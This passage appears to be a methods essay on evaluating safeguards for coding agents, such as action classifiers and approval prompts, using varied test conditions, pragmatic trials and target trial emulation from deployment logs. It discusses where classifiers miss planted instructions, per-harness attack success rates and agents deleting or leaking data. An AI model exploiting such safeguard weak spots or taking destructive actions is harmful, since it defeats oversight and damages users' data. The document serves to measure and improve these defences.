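The first step is to decide what is being tested. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluation should state which components are under test and which outside conditions it fixes or varies. Any claim of robustness then covers only those conditions. If a company sells an action classifier for use in many harnesses, the harness is a condition to vary. If it sells the classifier and harness together, the harness is part of what is being tested.

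The company then needs a set of dangerous and harmless actions for which people have agreed on the right decision. It would present the same actions under different conditions, for example:

| Condition | First setting | Second setting | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's phrasing | precise instruction | short request | long message with loose remarks |
| Permission layout | one project folder | several shared folders | administrator access |
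| Tool format | shell command | structured tool call | script that the agent writes and runs |
| Session length | first few actions | after 50 actions | after 200 actions |
| Agent software | harness A | harness B | harness C |

Test writers who reword a request should check that the right decision stays the same. "Delete my old branches" and "clean up the branches" sound similar, but the second could include a colleague's work. The test should also contain pairs in which the user clearly gives permission in one version and not in the other. Otherwise a classifier could score well on the test while ignoring what the user said.

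Five conditions with three settings each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or cells. With 50 dangerous and 200 harmless actions per cell, a full test would need 60,750 runs. A standard design called an orthogonal array needs only 18 cells, or 4,500 runs, and includes every pair of settings twice. It would catch a classifier that fails whenever a long session has administrator access, but could miss a failure that requires three particular settings at once.

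For each cell, the company should report the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, the share of actions that reached the safeguard and the share of legitimate tasks the agent finished. The summary should give the mean, the spread between cells and the worst cell. The worst cell matters most for planted instructions, because attackers can look for the weakest setting and use it repeatedly.

The worst of many cells will look bad partly by chance. If the true miss rate were 10% in all 18 cells and each cell had 50 dangerous actions, the worst cell would typically show 9 misses, or 18%. The company should therefore run the worst cell again with new actions and report the second result, which doesn't have this bias.

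Chance also inflates the spread. In this example, random error alone gives the cells a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, the true one is about √(8² − 4.2²), or 6.8 points.

### Test averages and field frequencies

A varied test shows whether a safeguard keeps working across the chosen conditions, but not how often each condition occurs in real use. Its average result therefore depends on how much weight the designer gave each condition. For limits on file locations, the average attack success rate of 46.9% gives equal weight to four harnesses. If a company used Codex CLI for 90% of such work and Claude Code for the rest, the same results would imply a rate of 9.8% (0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 97.5%). With the shares reversed, the rate would be 87.8%.

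As with simulated miles, adding more cells won't show which of these figures applies. The test also can't show how often agents meet planted instructions or attempt something destructive, because the researchers put the danger there themselves.

A company that doesn't know its own mix of actions and conditions can still use the miss rate in the worst cell as an upper limit. Its overall miss rate is a weighted average of the rates in the cells, so it can't exceed the highest of them if those rates are accurate. This limit applies only to the kinds of action and conditions in the test, and a permission layout that nobody thought to include could have a higher miss rate than any cell tested.

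## Designing pragmatic trials of agent safeguards

A varied test still relies on dangers that its designers planted. To find out how much harm a safeguard prevents in ordinary work, a company would have to run a pragmatic trial, in which it randomly assigns different safeguards to real users and counts what goes wrong. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool for planning such trials in medicine. It revises the earlier PRECIS tool by adding scores, and rates a trial on nine dimensions from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). A score is high when the trial closely matches the conditions in which people will use its result.

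### Nine design choices

Each dimension has an equivalent in safeguard testing:

| Dimension | What the tester decides | Close to 1 | Close to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | whose sessions count | security engineers only | everyone who would get the safeguard |
| Recruitment | how people join | paid panel | ordinary customers, through a notice in the product |
| Setting | where the agent works | sandbox with invented files | users' own projects and live systems |
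| Organisation | what support the safeguard has | security team reads the logs daily | support that customers normally have |
| Flexibility of delivery | who configures it | researchers fix every setting | each organisation sets its own rules |
| Flexibility of adherence | whether people can ignore it | locked on, with checks on attention | users can click through or switch it off |
| Follow-up | how closely researchers watch | recordings and interviews | routine logs |
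| Primary outcome | what counts as success | blocking planted commands | less loss of data, money or working time |
| Primary analysis | whose results count | only people who used it as intended | everyone, by assigned group |

The right score depends on where the result will apply. Loudon and colleagues give the example of a trial in the country's most specialised intensive care units. Its setting is pragmatic if the result is meant for those units, and more explanatory if it is meant for all intensive care. Similarly, a test on a bank's security team is realistic for that team but not for a small web company.

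A company can also define the safeguard as the software plus a demanding resource, such as someone who reads the logs every day. The resource then no longer lowers the organisation score.

PRECIS-2 is about whether a result applies elsewhere, so a trial can score 5 on every dimension and still be biased. There is also no target score, and an explanatory trial that scores 1 throughout may be what its designers need.

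### Safeguards that work through people

An approval prompt protects a database only if the engineer who sees it makes a good decision. The standard version of PRECIS-2 is an awkward fit for this because it was designed mainly for treatments that patients receive. Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021), in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*, adapted it for trials of ways to change what health professionals do, such as training or feedback. In a trial of an approval prompt, the engineer corresponds to the health professional, and the people whose data is at risk correspond to the patients.

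This provider version scores how freely an organisation can adapt its methods of getting people to use the safeguard, such as training and default settings. It separately scores how freely the engineer can adapt the check itself, perhaps by reading every database command closely and glancing at the rest. Another dimension covers the time, money and staff behind the effort. The original surgical checklist pilot would score low on that dimension because it supplied local leaders, feedback and a data collector.

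The standard version fits better for a sandbox or a classifier that acts without asking anyone. The provider version also counts an outcome as pragmatic if it matters to the professionals. Engineers may care most about fewer interruptions, while customers care about their records leaking, so a safeguard trial should keep harm as its main outcome. Norton and colleagues had tried their version on only four trial protocols and hadn't formally tested its reliability.

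They also advise researchers to describe usual practice before a trial starts and to track how it changes. That is difficult for coding agents, because some people read every prompt and others have switched them all off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of how developers work with agents, recruited participants through LinkedIn, referrals and the paid panel Prolific. It aimed for a range of practices rather than a representative sample, so it can suggest what to measure but can't show how common each habit is. An agent company's logs would be a better guide to that.

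### Two panel studies and a live trial

The table gives scores for Anthropic's study of paid testers, a smaller study with a paid panel, and a hypothetical live trial. The smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. The scores are judgements, and another rater could reasonably differ by a point.

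| Dimension | Anthropic's testers | Yan's panel | Hypothetical live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 2: professional testers | 3: intended users, but only in the US | 5: all active users |
| Recruitment | 1: paid by a vendor | 1: paid $10 | 4: notice with a way to opt out |
| Setting | 1: test environment | 1: simulation | 5: users' own work |
| Organisation | 4: ordinary prompts | 2: researchers checked every action's category | 5: normal support |
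| Delivery | 1: planted command | 1: scripted actions | 4: own rules, same software version |
| Adherence | 3: free to skim prompts | 3: free to approve anything | 5: free to switch it off |
| Follow-up | 2: one session | 1: timed session and questionnaires | 3: logs, plus review of a sample |
| Primary outcome | 1: planted command blocked | 2: unrequested actions blocked | 4: confirmed losses |
| Primary analysis | 5: all 1,053 testers | 3: excluded 8 of 121 | 5: everyone, as assigned |

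The live trial scores 4 on its primary outcome because independent reviewers would have to confirm the losses, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. It scores even lower on follow-up because someone would have to look for harm that users haven't noticed.

The two panel studies have similar scores but very different results. Testers in Anthropic's study blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while participants in Yan's study who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions. One likely reason is that 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulation were unrequested, so participants had plenty of practice finding them, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones. Dangerous actions are probably rarer in real work than in either study.

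Yan's study also shows that an explanatory design can leave out software errors that a live trial would include. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Researchers had categorized every action in advance so that software errors couldn't affect the comparison. In a separate test, the software that would normally assign the categories failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

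The group with rules did worse than the others even without it, and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people only for that group. PRECIS-2 doesn't score this type of flaw.

### Asthma tablets and inhalers

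A pragmatic trial by Price and colleagues (2011) compared leukotriene antagonist tablets with standard inhaled treatments for asthma at 53 British general practices. After two months, patients in the two groups reported a similar quality of life, although tightly controlled trials had tended to favour the inhalers. Patients took the tablets more regularly, which may have made up for a weaker effect. A moderately accurate safeguard could likewise work as well in practice as a more accurate one that people switch off more often.

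The trial also had weaknesses typical of pragmatic designs. Many patients switched treatments, which makes two groups look more alike. After two years, the researchers could no longer show that the treatments were equivalent. Nobody took a placebo, so similar results alone couldn't show that either treatment worked.

Recruitment is another compromise. The researchers started with a postal questionnaire, whose respondents may have been healthier and more motivated than the average patient. When it brought in too few people, they also recruited patients who came to the clinic. Loudon and colleagues would raise the recruitment score from 2 to 3 for that change.

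### Alerts for clinicians in Kenya

The closest thing to a field trial of an agent safeguard comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool checks a clinician's notes for mistakes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may choose to open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. Although the tool checks a person rather than an agent, it serves the same purpose of catching bad actions before they are carried out.

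An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda made the new version run automatically. The designers also had to limit the red alerts, because the tool at first raised them for minor gaps in a patient's history and clinicians could have started to ignore them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where some clinicians had an AI tool and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed notes from some of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. This amounted to one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so the result applies to the tool and the encouragement together.

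Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The reviewers judged care from the written record, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller records. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors of history-taking, where this problem is probably worst. Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the reviewing doctors' grades showed 13%. A company that uses a language model to judge harm in a safeguard trial should therefore have people check a sample of its judgments. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose model runs the tool.

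In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use the record system with the AI tool and 51 to use it without. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without, according to the medical news site ReachMD, although clinicians with the tool kept better notes and made better treatment plans.

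This result doesn't rule out an effect of the tool on patients. If the two groups were equal in size and the patients independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI to 0.8 points more. Patients of the same clinician aren't fully independent, so the true interval is wider. The data are therefore consistent with a reduction in failures of nearly a fifth, but also with a substantial increase. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe, but the interval is a reason for some caution about that claim too.

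The 14-day limit may also miss some benefits. A clinical officer told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the tool helped her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Such a child might have seemed well for the next two weeks. A safeguard trial with a short follow-up could miss a deleted archive that nobody needs until the end of the year.

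### Assigning safeguards in a live trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new action classifier prevents more harm than approval prompts. It could randomly assign each user one of the two as the default, let users change their settings as usual, and count harmful sessions over six months. The main analysis would be by intention to treat.

A group with no safeguard would give the clearest measure of benefit, but taking away protection that the company believes works would be unethical. Comparing two accepted safeguards avoids this problem. The company could also study people who already bypass every check, by inviting a random half of them to turn on the classifier and leaving the others' settings alone. Nobody would lose protection, though the result would apply only to people who choose to work without checks.

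The company also has to decide whether to randomize users or whole organisations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit according to how participants affect one another. Engineers at the same firm copy each other's settings and share code and servers, so one engineer's agent can delete another's work. Randomizing organisations keeps most of these effects within the same trial group. The company can reasonably randomize individual users if they mostly work alone.

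The guidelines also call for researchers to use the same version of the AI model throughout the trial. That makes the result easier to interpret, but after six months the result may describe a product that nobody uses. A more pragmatic choice is to update the model in both groups on the same day and record the date. The estimate then averages over several versions, and the company can check whether the difference between the groups changed after an update.

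Reviewers should judge possible losses without knowing which safeguard the user had, and should search for losses the same way in both groups. If they start from the log entries a classifier writes when it detects possible danger, they will find more losses in the classifier group just because they looked harder there.

### How many sessions a trial needs

Serious harm is rare, so a live trial has to be large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the share of sessions with serious harm in the two groups. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of sessions in each group is

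n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the new safeguard reduces harmful sessions from 2 to 1 per 10,000, the trial needs about 235,000 sessions per group. The expected number of harmful sessions is then only about 47 in the control group and 24 in the group with the new safeguard.

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but some users are more accident-prone than others. With m sessions per user and a correlation of ρ between sessions by the same user, the trial needs more sessions by a factor of

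1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 50 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Each group then needs about 466,000 sessions, or 9,300 users. A correlation of 0.02 is quite strong for such a rare event. If one of a user's sessions is harmful, any other session by that user has about a 2% chance of being harmful, roughly 100 times the average.

Other assumptions change the answer even more:

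| Hypothetical trial | Harm per 10,000 sessions | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions | 2 and 1 | 235,000 |
| 50 sessions per user, correlation 0.02 | 2 and 1 | 466,000 |
| 5,000 sessions per organisation, correlation 0.002 | 2 and 1 | 2.6 million |
| Independent, safeguard off for a quarter of the danger | 2 and 1.25 | 453,000 |
| Independent, two good safeguards | 1 and 0.8 | 3.5 million |

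Randomizing organisations requires many more sessions, because even a tiny correlation between sessions in the same organisation matters when each one contributes thousands. The fourth row shows why a company should choose the trial's size based on the effect it expects in ordinary use rather than the one from its laboratory tests. If people switch the safeguard off for a quarter of the dangerous work, the trial has to be nearly twice as large.

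The last row is a problem for ethical trials, because comparing two good safeguards protects everyone but the difference between them is likely to be small. A large agent company might still collect the millions of sessions needed, but a small one would have to join with others or choose a more common outcome.

The trial needs even more sessions if some harm goes undetected. If reviewers find only half of the losses in each group, the observed rates fall to 1 and 0.5 per 10,000, and the required number of sessions doubles.

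### Near misses as substitute outcomes

The Kenyan trial had a similar problem. Epocrates, a medical reference service, says that detecting a modest benefit there would take more than 100,000 patients, so future trials may need to measure the quality of decisions or combine several outcomes.

For an agent, the natural substitute is a near miss, such as deleting a file that someone can restore from a backup. If near misses are 20 times as common as serious harm and a safeguard also halves them, from 40 to 20 per 10,000 sessions, a trial would need about 11,700 independent sessions per group instead of 235,000.

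"Near miss" has to mean the same thing in both groups. If it means any dangerous action that a safeguard blocked, the group with the better safeguard will have more near misses. A sounder definition is a dangerous action that went ahead but did no lasting damage. Reviewers can then look for these actions in a random sample of sessions from each group.

A safeguard that reduces near misses may not reduce disasters. A classifier might be good at stopping careless deletions in folders with backups but miss the rarer commands that destroy the backups as well. In medicine, doctors used to give heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. A trial that began in the late 1980s then found that more patients died with the drugs than without them. A safeguard trial that relies on near misses should therefore also report every serious loss, even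 if there are too few to compare.

### Consent and stopping rules

The 2026 guidelines call for ethics review and informed consent, including clear information about data processing and interaction logging. Participants should consent actively rather than through a pre-ticked box. Researchers who deceive participants need an ethics board's approval and must explain the deception afterwards. A live trial has little need for deception because the company doesn't plant any dangers and can say openly that it is comparing two safety settings.

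Asking everyone to opt in would still make the trial less pragmatic, because it could run into the same recruitment problem as METR's second trial. If the trial compares two accepted safeguards, an ethics board might allow a clear notice and an easy way to opt out instead. If the trial assigns safeguards to whole organisations, a manager could agree to the assignment, while employees decide whether researchers may read their sessions.

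Customers whose records are on those systems could suffer the worst harm but can't realistically give consent, which is a strong argument for independent oversight of the trial. Yan's study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no institution to provide one. The risk was low because the assistant was simulated and couldn't touch real accounts, but a live trial without review would be much harder to defend.

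Before the trial, the company should decide what would make it stop early. The guidelines recommend thresholds that trigger a review or a pause, but these mostly concern data quality, such as too many people dropping out of one group. To monitor harm, the company can do what medical trials do and have an independent committee look at the results at planned times.

Testing for a difference repeatedly during a trial makes a false positive more likely. If the committee tests five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference even when the safeguards are equally good. A simple remedy is to stop early only if the p-value is below 0.001. Suppose that the groups are equal in size and have had 36 independent harmful sessions between them. A split of 24 to 12 has a p-value of about 0.07, so the trial would continue, and it would stop early only if the split were at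 least as uneven as 29 to 7.

The committee can reasonably require less evidence to stop a trial when the new safeguard seems worse than when it seems better. Trials that stop early because of a large benefit tend to overstate it, since they are more likely to stop when chance makes the treatment look better than it is. A single disaster, such as the loss of a hospital's records, could justify a pause while engineers find the cause, regardless of the p-value.

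### Where the 2026 guidelines fit

The guidelines were written for trials that compare the performance of people who have access to AI with that of people who don't. In a safeguard trial, everyone has an agent. Many of the recommendations still apply, such as registering the plan in advance, choosing a single main outcome, analysing people by the group they were assigned to, and disclosing support from a company whose product is under test.

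The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI. This would raise the basic sample from 235,000 to about 400,000 sessions per group. They allow a less strict threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 participants per group. The trial described above, with 9,300 users per group, would qualify.

Other recommendations would make a safeguard trial more explanatory. One is to screen out careless participants with attention checks. But people who approve prompts without reading them are among the main reasons to run the trial, and excluding them would make approval prompts look better than they are. Another is to give both groups the same interface apart from the AI. That works when the trial isn't testing the interface, as in the Kenyan trial, where both groups used the same record system. An approval prompt is part of the interface,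 so the two groups in a safeguard trial have to see different interfaces.

The guidelines come from a workshop paper, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials. They are most useful as a checklist, and a company that departs from a guideline should explain why in the trial plan.

### When an explanatory test is better

Explanatory tests are better for finding out why a safeguard works. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies actions that are harmless one at a time but add up to something forbidden. It assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed them in order of time and the other grouped them by their combined consequences. A difference between those two groups would be evidence that the arrangement matters. In a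 live trial, the facts would differ from one request to the next, so it would be hard to separate their effect from the layout's.

With 20 volunteers per screen, such a study can detect only large differences, and people recruited through social media may not be typical. These limits matter less for choosing which layout to develop than for predicting how many accidents it will prevent.

An explanatory test is also the only practical choice for attacks too rare to appear even in a large trial and for actions too destructive to risk on a live system. Researchers have to plant the rare attacks in a sandbox.

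A cheap explanatory test should usually come before a live trial. If a classifier misses most of the obvious dangers under favourable conditions, it is unlikely to do better in ordinary use, and the company can avoid paying for a trial of half a million sessions. Failure on a deliberately difficult test is less decisive, because the cases in it may be rare in real work. Norton and colleagues expect a young field to begin with more explanatory trials and move on to pragmatic ones later. Research on agent safeguards is still young, but companies are already making safeguards the default for their customers, so it is already urgent to find out how well those safeguards work in ordinary use.

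## Estimating safeguard effects from deployment records

A company that can't run a randomized trial of its safeguards still has records of what agents did under each of them. Comparing those records can be misleading because people chose their own safeguards. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical records, and *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) describes a method for addressing it called target trial emulation. Researchers write down the randomized trial they would have liked to run, called the target trial, and then copy it as closely as the records allow.

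### The seven parts of a target trial

Hernán and Robins take the example of whether hormone therapy after the menopause affects the risk of breast cancer within five years. The protocol has seven parts:

| Part | Target trial | Copy in health records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years | same rules, using only what the records showed at the start |
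| Strategies | start hormone therapy and stay on it unless a serious illness develops, or never take it | sort women by whether they started |
| Assignment | random, and everyone knows who takes what | adjust for confounding |
| Follow-up | from assignment to breast cancer, death, loss of contact or five years | from the moment a woman is eligible and starts or doesn't start |
| Outcome | breast cancer that an oncologist diagnoses | diagnosis codes, checked against medical notes |
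| Causal contrast | effect of being assigned to therapy, and effect of following the assignment | effect of starting, and effect of staying on it |
| Analysis | compare five-year risks, adjusting for dropout and for people who stop | the same, plus the adjustment for confounding |

Filling in the last column shows where the records are inadequate. A "breast cancer" code may mean only that a doctor suspected cancer and ordered a test. Doctors may also look harder for cancer in women on hormone therapy, which would raise the number of diagnoses even if the therapy were harmless. An agent's log has similar gaps, since an entry for a deleted file doesn't show whether anyone needed the file.

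Records can only stand in for a pragmatic trial, because nobody in ordinary care takes a placebo or has researchers enforcing the treatment.

### Choosing when the clock starts

Time zero is when follow-up begins, and it should also be when a person meets the eligibility rules and takes up one of the strategies. A randomized trial aligns these three events almost automatically, but researchers working from records have to choose time zero afterwards. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 drug studies in which more than three-quarters had at least one avoidable bias from getting this wrong.

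Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, give the example of aspirin after surgery for colon cancer. Suppose researchers count patients as aspirin users if they filled at least three prescriptions after time zero, which takes at least a year. Everyone in the aspirin group must have survived that year, because anyone who died sooner couldn't have filled the third prescription. Epidemiologists call this period of guaranteed survival "immortal time". It makes aspirin look protective even if the drug has no effect.

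The same mistake is easy to make with agents, because Claude Code users can change modes in the middle of a session. Take 10,000 invented sessions that all begin with approval prompts. In each half of a session there is a 2% chance of a serious accident, which ends the session, and the classifier makes no difference to it. Half of the sessions that reach the midpoint then switch to the classifier:

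| | Sessions | Accidents in first half | Accidents in second half | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the classifier | 4,900 | 0 | 98 | 2.0% |
| Never switched | 5,100 | 200 | 98 | 5.8% |

The classifier seems to prevent two-thirds of accidents, but only because sessions with an early accident could not switch afterwards. If the analyst counts accidents only from the midpoint onward in all sessions, each group has 98 accidents in 4,900 sessions, which correctly shows no effect.

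Errors of this size also occur in published research. Hansford and colleagues describe three cases in which researchers redid an analysis with a proper time zero. The figures are hazard ratios, except that the first one for statins is an odds ratio:

| Comparison | Flawed design | Corrected design | Randomized evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemotherapy for ovarian cancer | 0.56 | 1.12 | compatible with the corrected result |
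| Shorter or longer chemotherapy for colon cancer | 3.33 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Statins and the risk of cancer | 0.23 | 1.02 | no effect |

The exact match for colon cancer is partly luck, since the confidence interval of the corrected result ran from 0.43 to 2.14. The flawed statin figure isn't a perfect comparison either, because it was for lung cancer in people who had taken statins for more than four years. But it implied that statins prevent three-quarters of lung cancers in that group, which is implausible.

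The statin studies had a second fault: they included people who had been taking the drug for some time before follow-up began. Studies of hormone therapy and heart disease did the same, so women who had come to harm soon after starting were less likely to be included. These studies suggested that the therapy protected women, but a randomized trial found that it increased their risk. When researchers reanalyzed the observational data, comparing women who had just started the therapy with women who hadn't, they found an increase similar to the trial's. A company that studies only long-standing users of its classifier could likewise miss everyone who had an accident in the first week and switched it off.

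Sometimes the analyst can't tell from the records at time zero which strategy a person is following. Suppose a company compares "switch to the classifier within a week of its release" with "never switch". On the first day, anyone who hasn't switched yet fits both descriptions. The analyst can put a copy of that user in each group, then drop each copy once the user's behaviour no longer fits that group's strategy. An accident on the third day, before the user switches, counts in both groups, so neither gets an unfair advantage. The remaining copies aren't a random sample, so the analyst has to give some of them extra weight to stand in for similar copies that were dropped.

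Another option is to start a new emulated trial every week, enter everyone eligible that week, and pool the results. This uses more of the data, but it can estimate the effect for a different mix of patients than an ordinary trial would. In the simulations in *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials* (Wiener, Latour and colleagues, 2026), people entered again later, when their disease was often worse. If the drug worked less well in severe disease, the pooled estimate differed from an ordinary trial's even after adjustment for confounding. Reweighting the results to the ordinary trial's mix of patients removed the difference.

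### Inverse-probability weighting

Even with the right time zero, people who chose the classifier may differ from those who didn't. Inverse-probability weighting is one way to adjust for this. Each session gets the weight

weight = 1 / (probability that a session like this one would use the mode it did use)

A session therefore gets more weight if its mode is unusual for its type of work, because it represents the many similar sessions that used the other mode.

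In this invented example, risky work is ten times as dangerous as routine work, and the classifier halves the danger of both. People mostly keep approval prompts on for risky work:

| Work and mode | Sessions | Harmful | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, prompts | 1,600 | 80 | 1.25 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Risky, classifier | 400 | 10 | 5 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Routine, prompts | 2,000 | 10 | 4 | 8,000 | 40 |
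| Routine, classifier | 6,000 | 15 | 1.33 | 8,000 | 20 |

Without weights, 2.5% of sessions with prompts are harmful (90 of 3,600), compared with 0.4% of sessions with the classifier (25 of 6,400), so the classifier appears to prevent 84% of the harm. Weighting gives both groups the same mixture of work and changes the rates to 1.4% and 0.7%, which correctly shows that the classifier halves the harm.

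This works only under several assumptions. One is no unmeasured confounding, which means the records must contain everything that affects both the choice of mode and the risk of harm. A log may show which folder an agent worked in and how many commands it ran, but not how careful the user is.

Another assumption is positivity, meaning that every kind of session has some chance of using either mode. Suppose only 4 of the 2,000 risky sessions in the example had used the classifier. Each would have a weight of 500, so a single accident among them would raise the classifier's weighted harm rate by 5 percentage points. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the classifier group's 6,004 sessions would contain about as much information as 99 equally weighted ones.

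In *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) suggest restricting the analysis to the kinds of people found in both treatment groups, though the result then applies only to them. They also say that researchers should sometimes conclude that the data can't support a causal claim, for instance when important confounders are missing altogether.

Each strategy also has to mean roughly the same thing for everyone. "Approval prompts" is a poor label because users configure them differently. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 43% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any code through an interpreter such as Python, so manual approval for them was quite different from reading every command. Finally, the estimated probabilities have to be accurate, which is harder with dozens of characteristics than with one.

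Nobody can prove from the records that confounding is gone, but Hernán and Robins describe some checks, such as looking at an outcome that the treatment can't affect. For a safeguard such as a classifier, the analyst could use losses from the months before anyone had it. If, after weighting, future classifier users already had fewer losses in those months than the comparison group, the groups differed in some way that the weights didn't capture.

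### Emulations of 32 randomized trials

The best way to test emulation is to emulate trials that researchers have actually run. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers registered a protocol before looking at outcomes. They compared people who had just started each drug, matched on more than 100 characteristics.

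| Agreement with the trials | All 32 | 16 closer copies | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Adjustment moved some estimates much closer to the trial results. In the LEADER trial, a diabetes drug lowered the rate of serious heart problems, with a hazard ratio of 0.87. The unadjusted comparison in the claims data gave 0.57, and adjustment brought it to 0.82. For the blood-pressure trial ONTARGET, which found a hazard ratio of 1.01, adjustment closed only about half the gap, moving the estimate from 0.68 to 0.83. The largest disagreement was over IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease. The trial found a 15% reduction in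 the outcome, while the emulation found a 13% increase, and both confidence intervals excluded zero effect.

The 0.93 is probably too high to expect from other studies. Wang and Schneeweiss picked trials that looked feasible to copy, and they decided how to classify the closer copies only after the project had started. The results of 30 of the trials were already known. They finished emulating the other two before the results came out, and both emulations agreed with the trials. One of these agreements is weak evidence because the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so nearly any estimate would have agreed with it.

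A broader review found less agreement. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between their estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial more closely. On average the emulations gave estimates close to those of the trials (the ratio of the two was 0.97, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.03), but individual pairs could differ widely.

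Some of the disagreement comes from features of trials that researchers can't reproduce using records. Wang and colleagues describe a reanalysis of RCT-DUPLICATE that found three such features: treatment began in hospital, where claims data don't record drugs; patients had to stop an existing treatment when they joined the trial; and effects took a long time to appear. But in their own larger collection, the design features in their final model explained only about a tenth of the variation in agreement. A company therefore can't assume that its emulation is accurate just because it meets a list of design criteria.

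Nearly all of this evidence is about drugs. Wang and colleagues excluded behavioural and policy interventions because they vary with context and are hard to measure. An approval prompt is more like those interventions than like a drug, so emulations of safeguard trials could be less accurate than the figures above suggest.

### What the method can't repair

Many emulations leave out details that readers need to judge them. The 2025 TARGET statement addresses this with a 21-item checklist, which *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* describes as a minimum for reporting. Among other things, researchers should describe each part of the target trial and how they emulated it. A study can report every item and still be badly confounded, so the checklist doesn't measure quality.

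Critics and supporters of target trial emulation agree that its main limitation is the data it relies on. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) says that it solves problems of incorrect design but not problems caused by limited data. *"Target Trial Emulation" for Observational Studies* (Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2024) calls it useful but "not a panacea", and points to missing records and unmeasured confounding. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) objects to the name because "emulation" may suggest a closer likeness to a randomized trial than observational data can achieve.

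Vart's concern seems reasonable, since a table with seven rows can make a weak comparison look rigorous. But agent companies have an advantage over most epidemiologists because they decide what their software records. Hernán and Robins note that writing out the target trial helps identify the data worth collecting. A company could start recording whether a folder has a backup, how long someone looked at a prompt before approving it, and whether the agent had access to live systems.

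### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has published one comparison of its classifier with manual approval in real use. The comparison used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 might be overwriting a scratch file, 7 deleting rows from a production database, and 10 leaking a company's entire source code.

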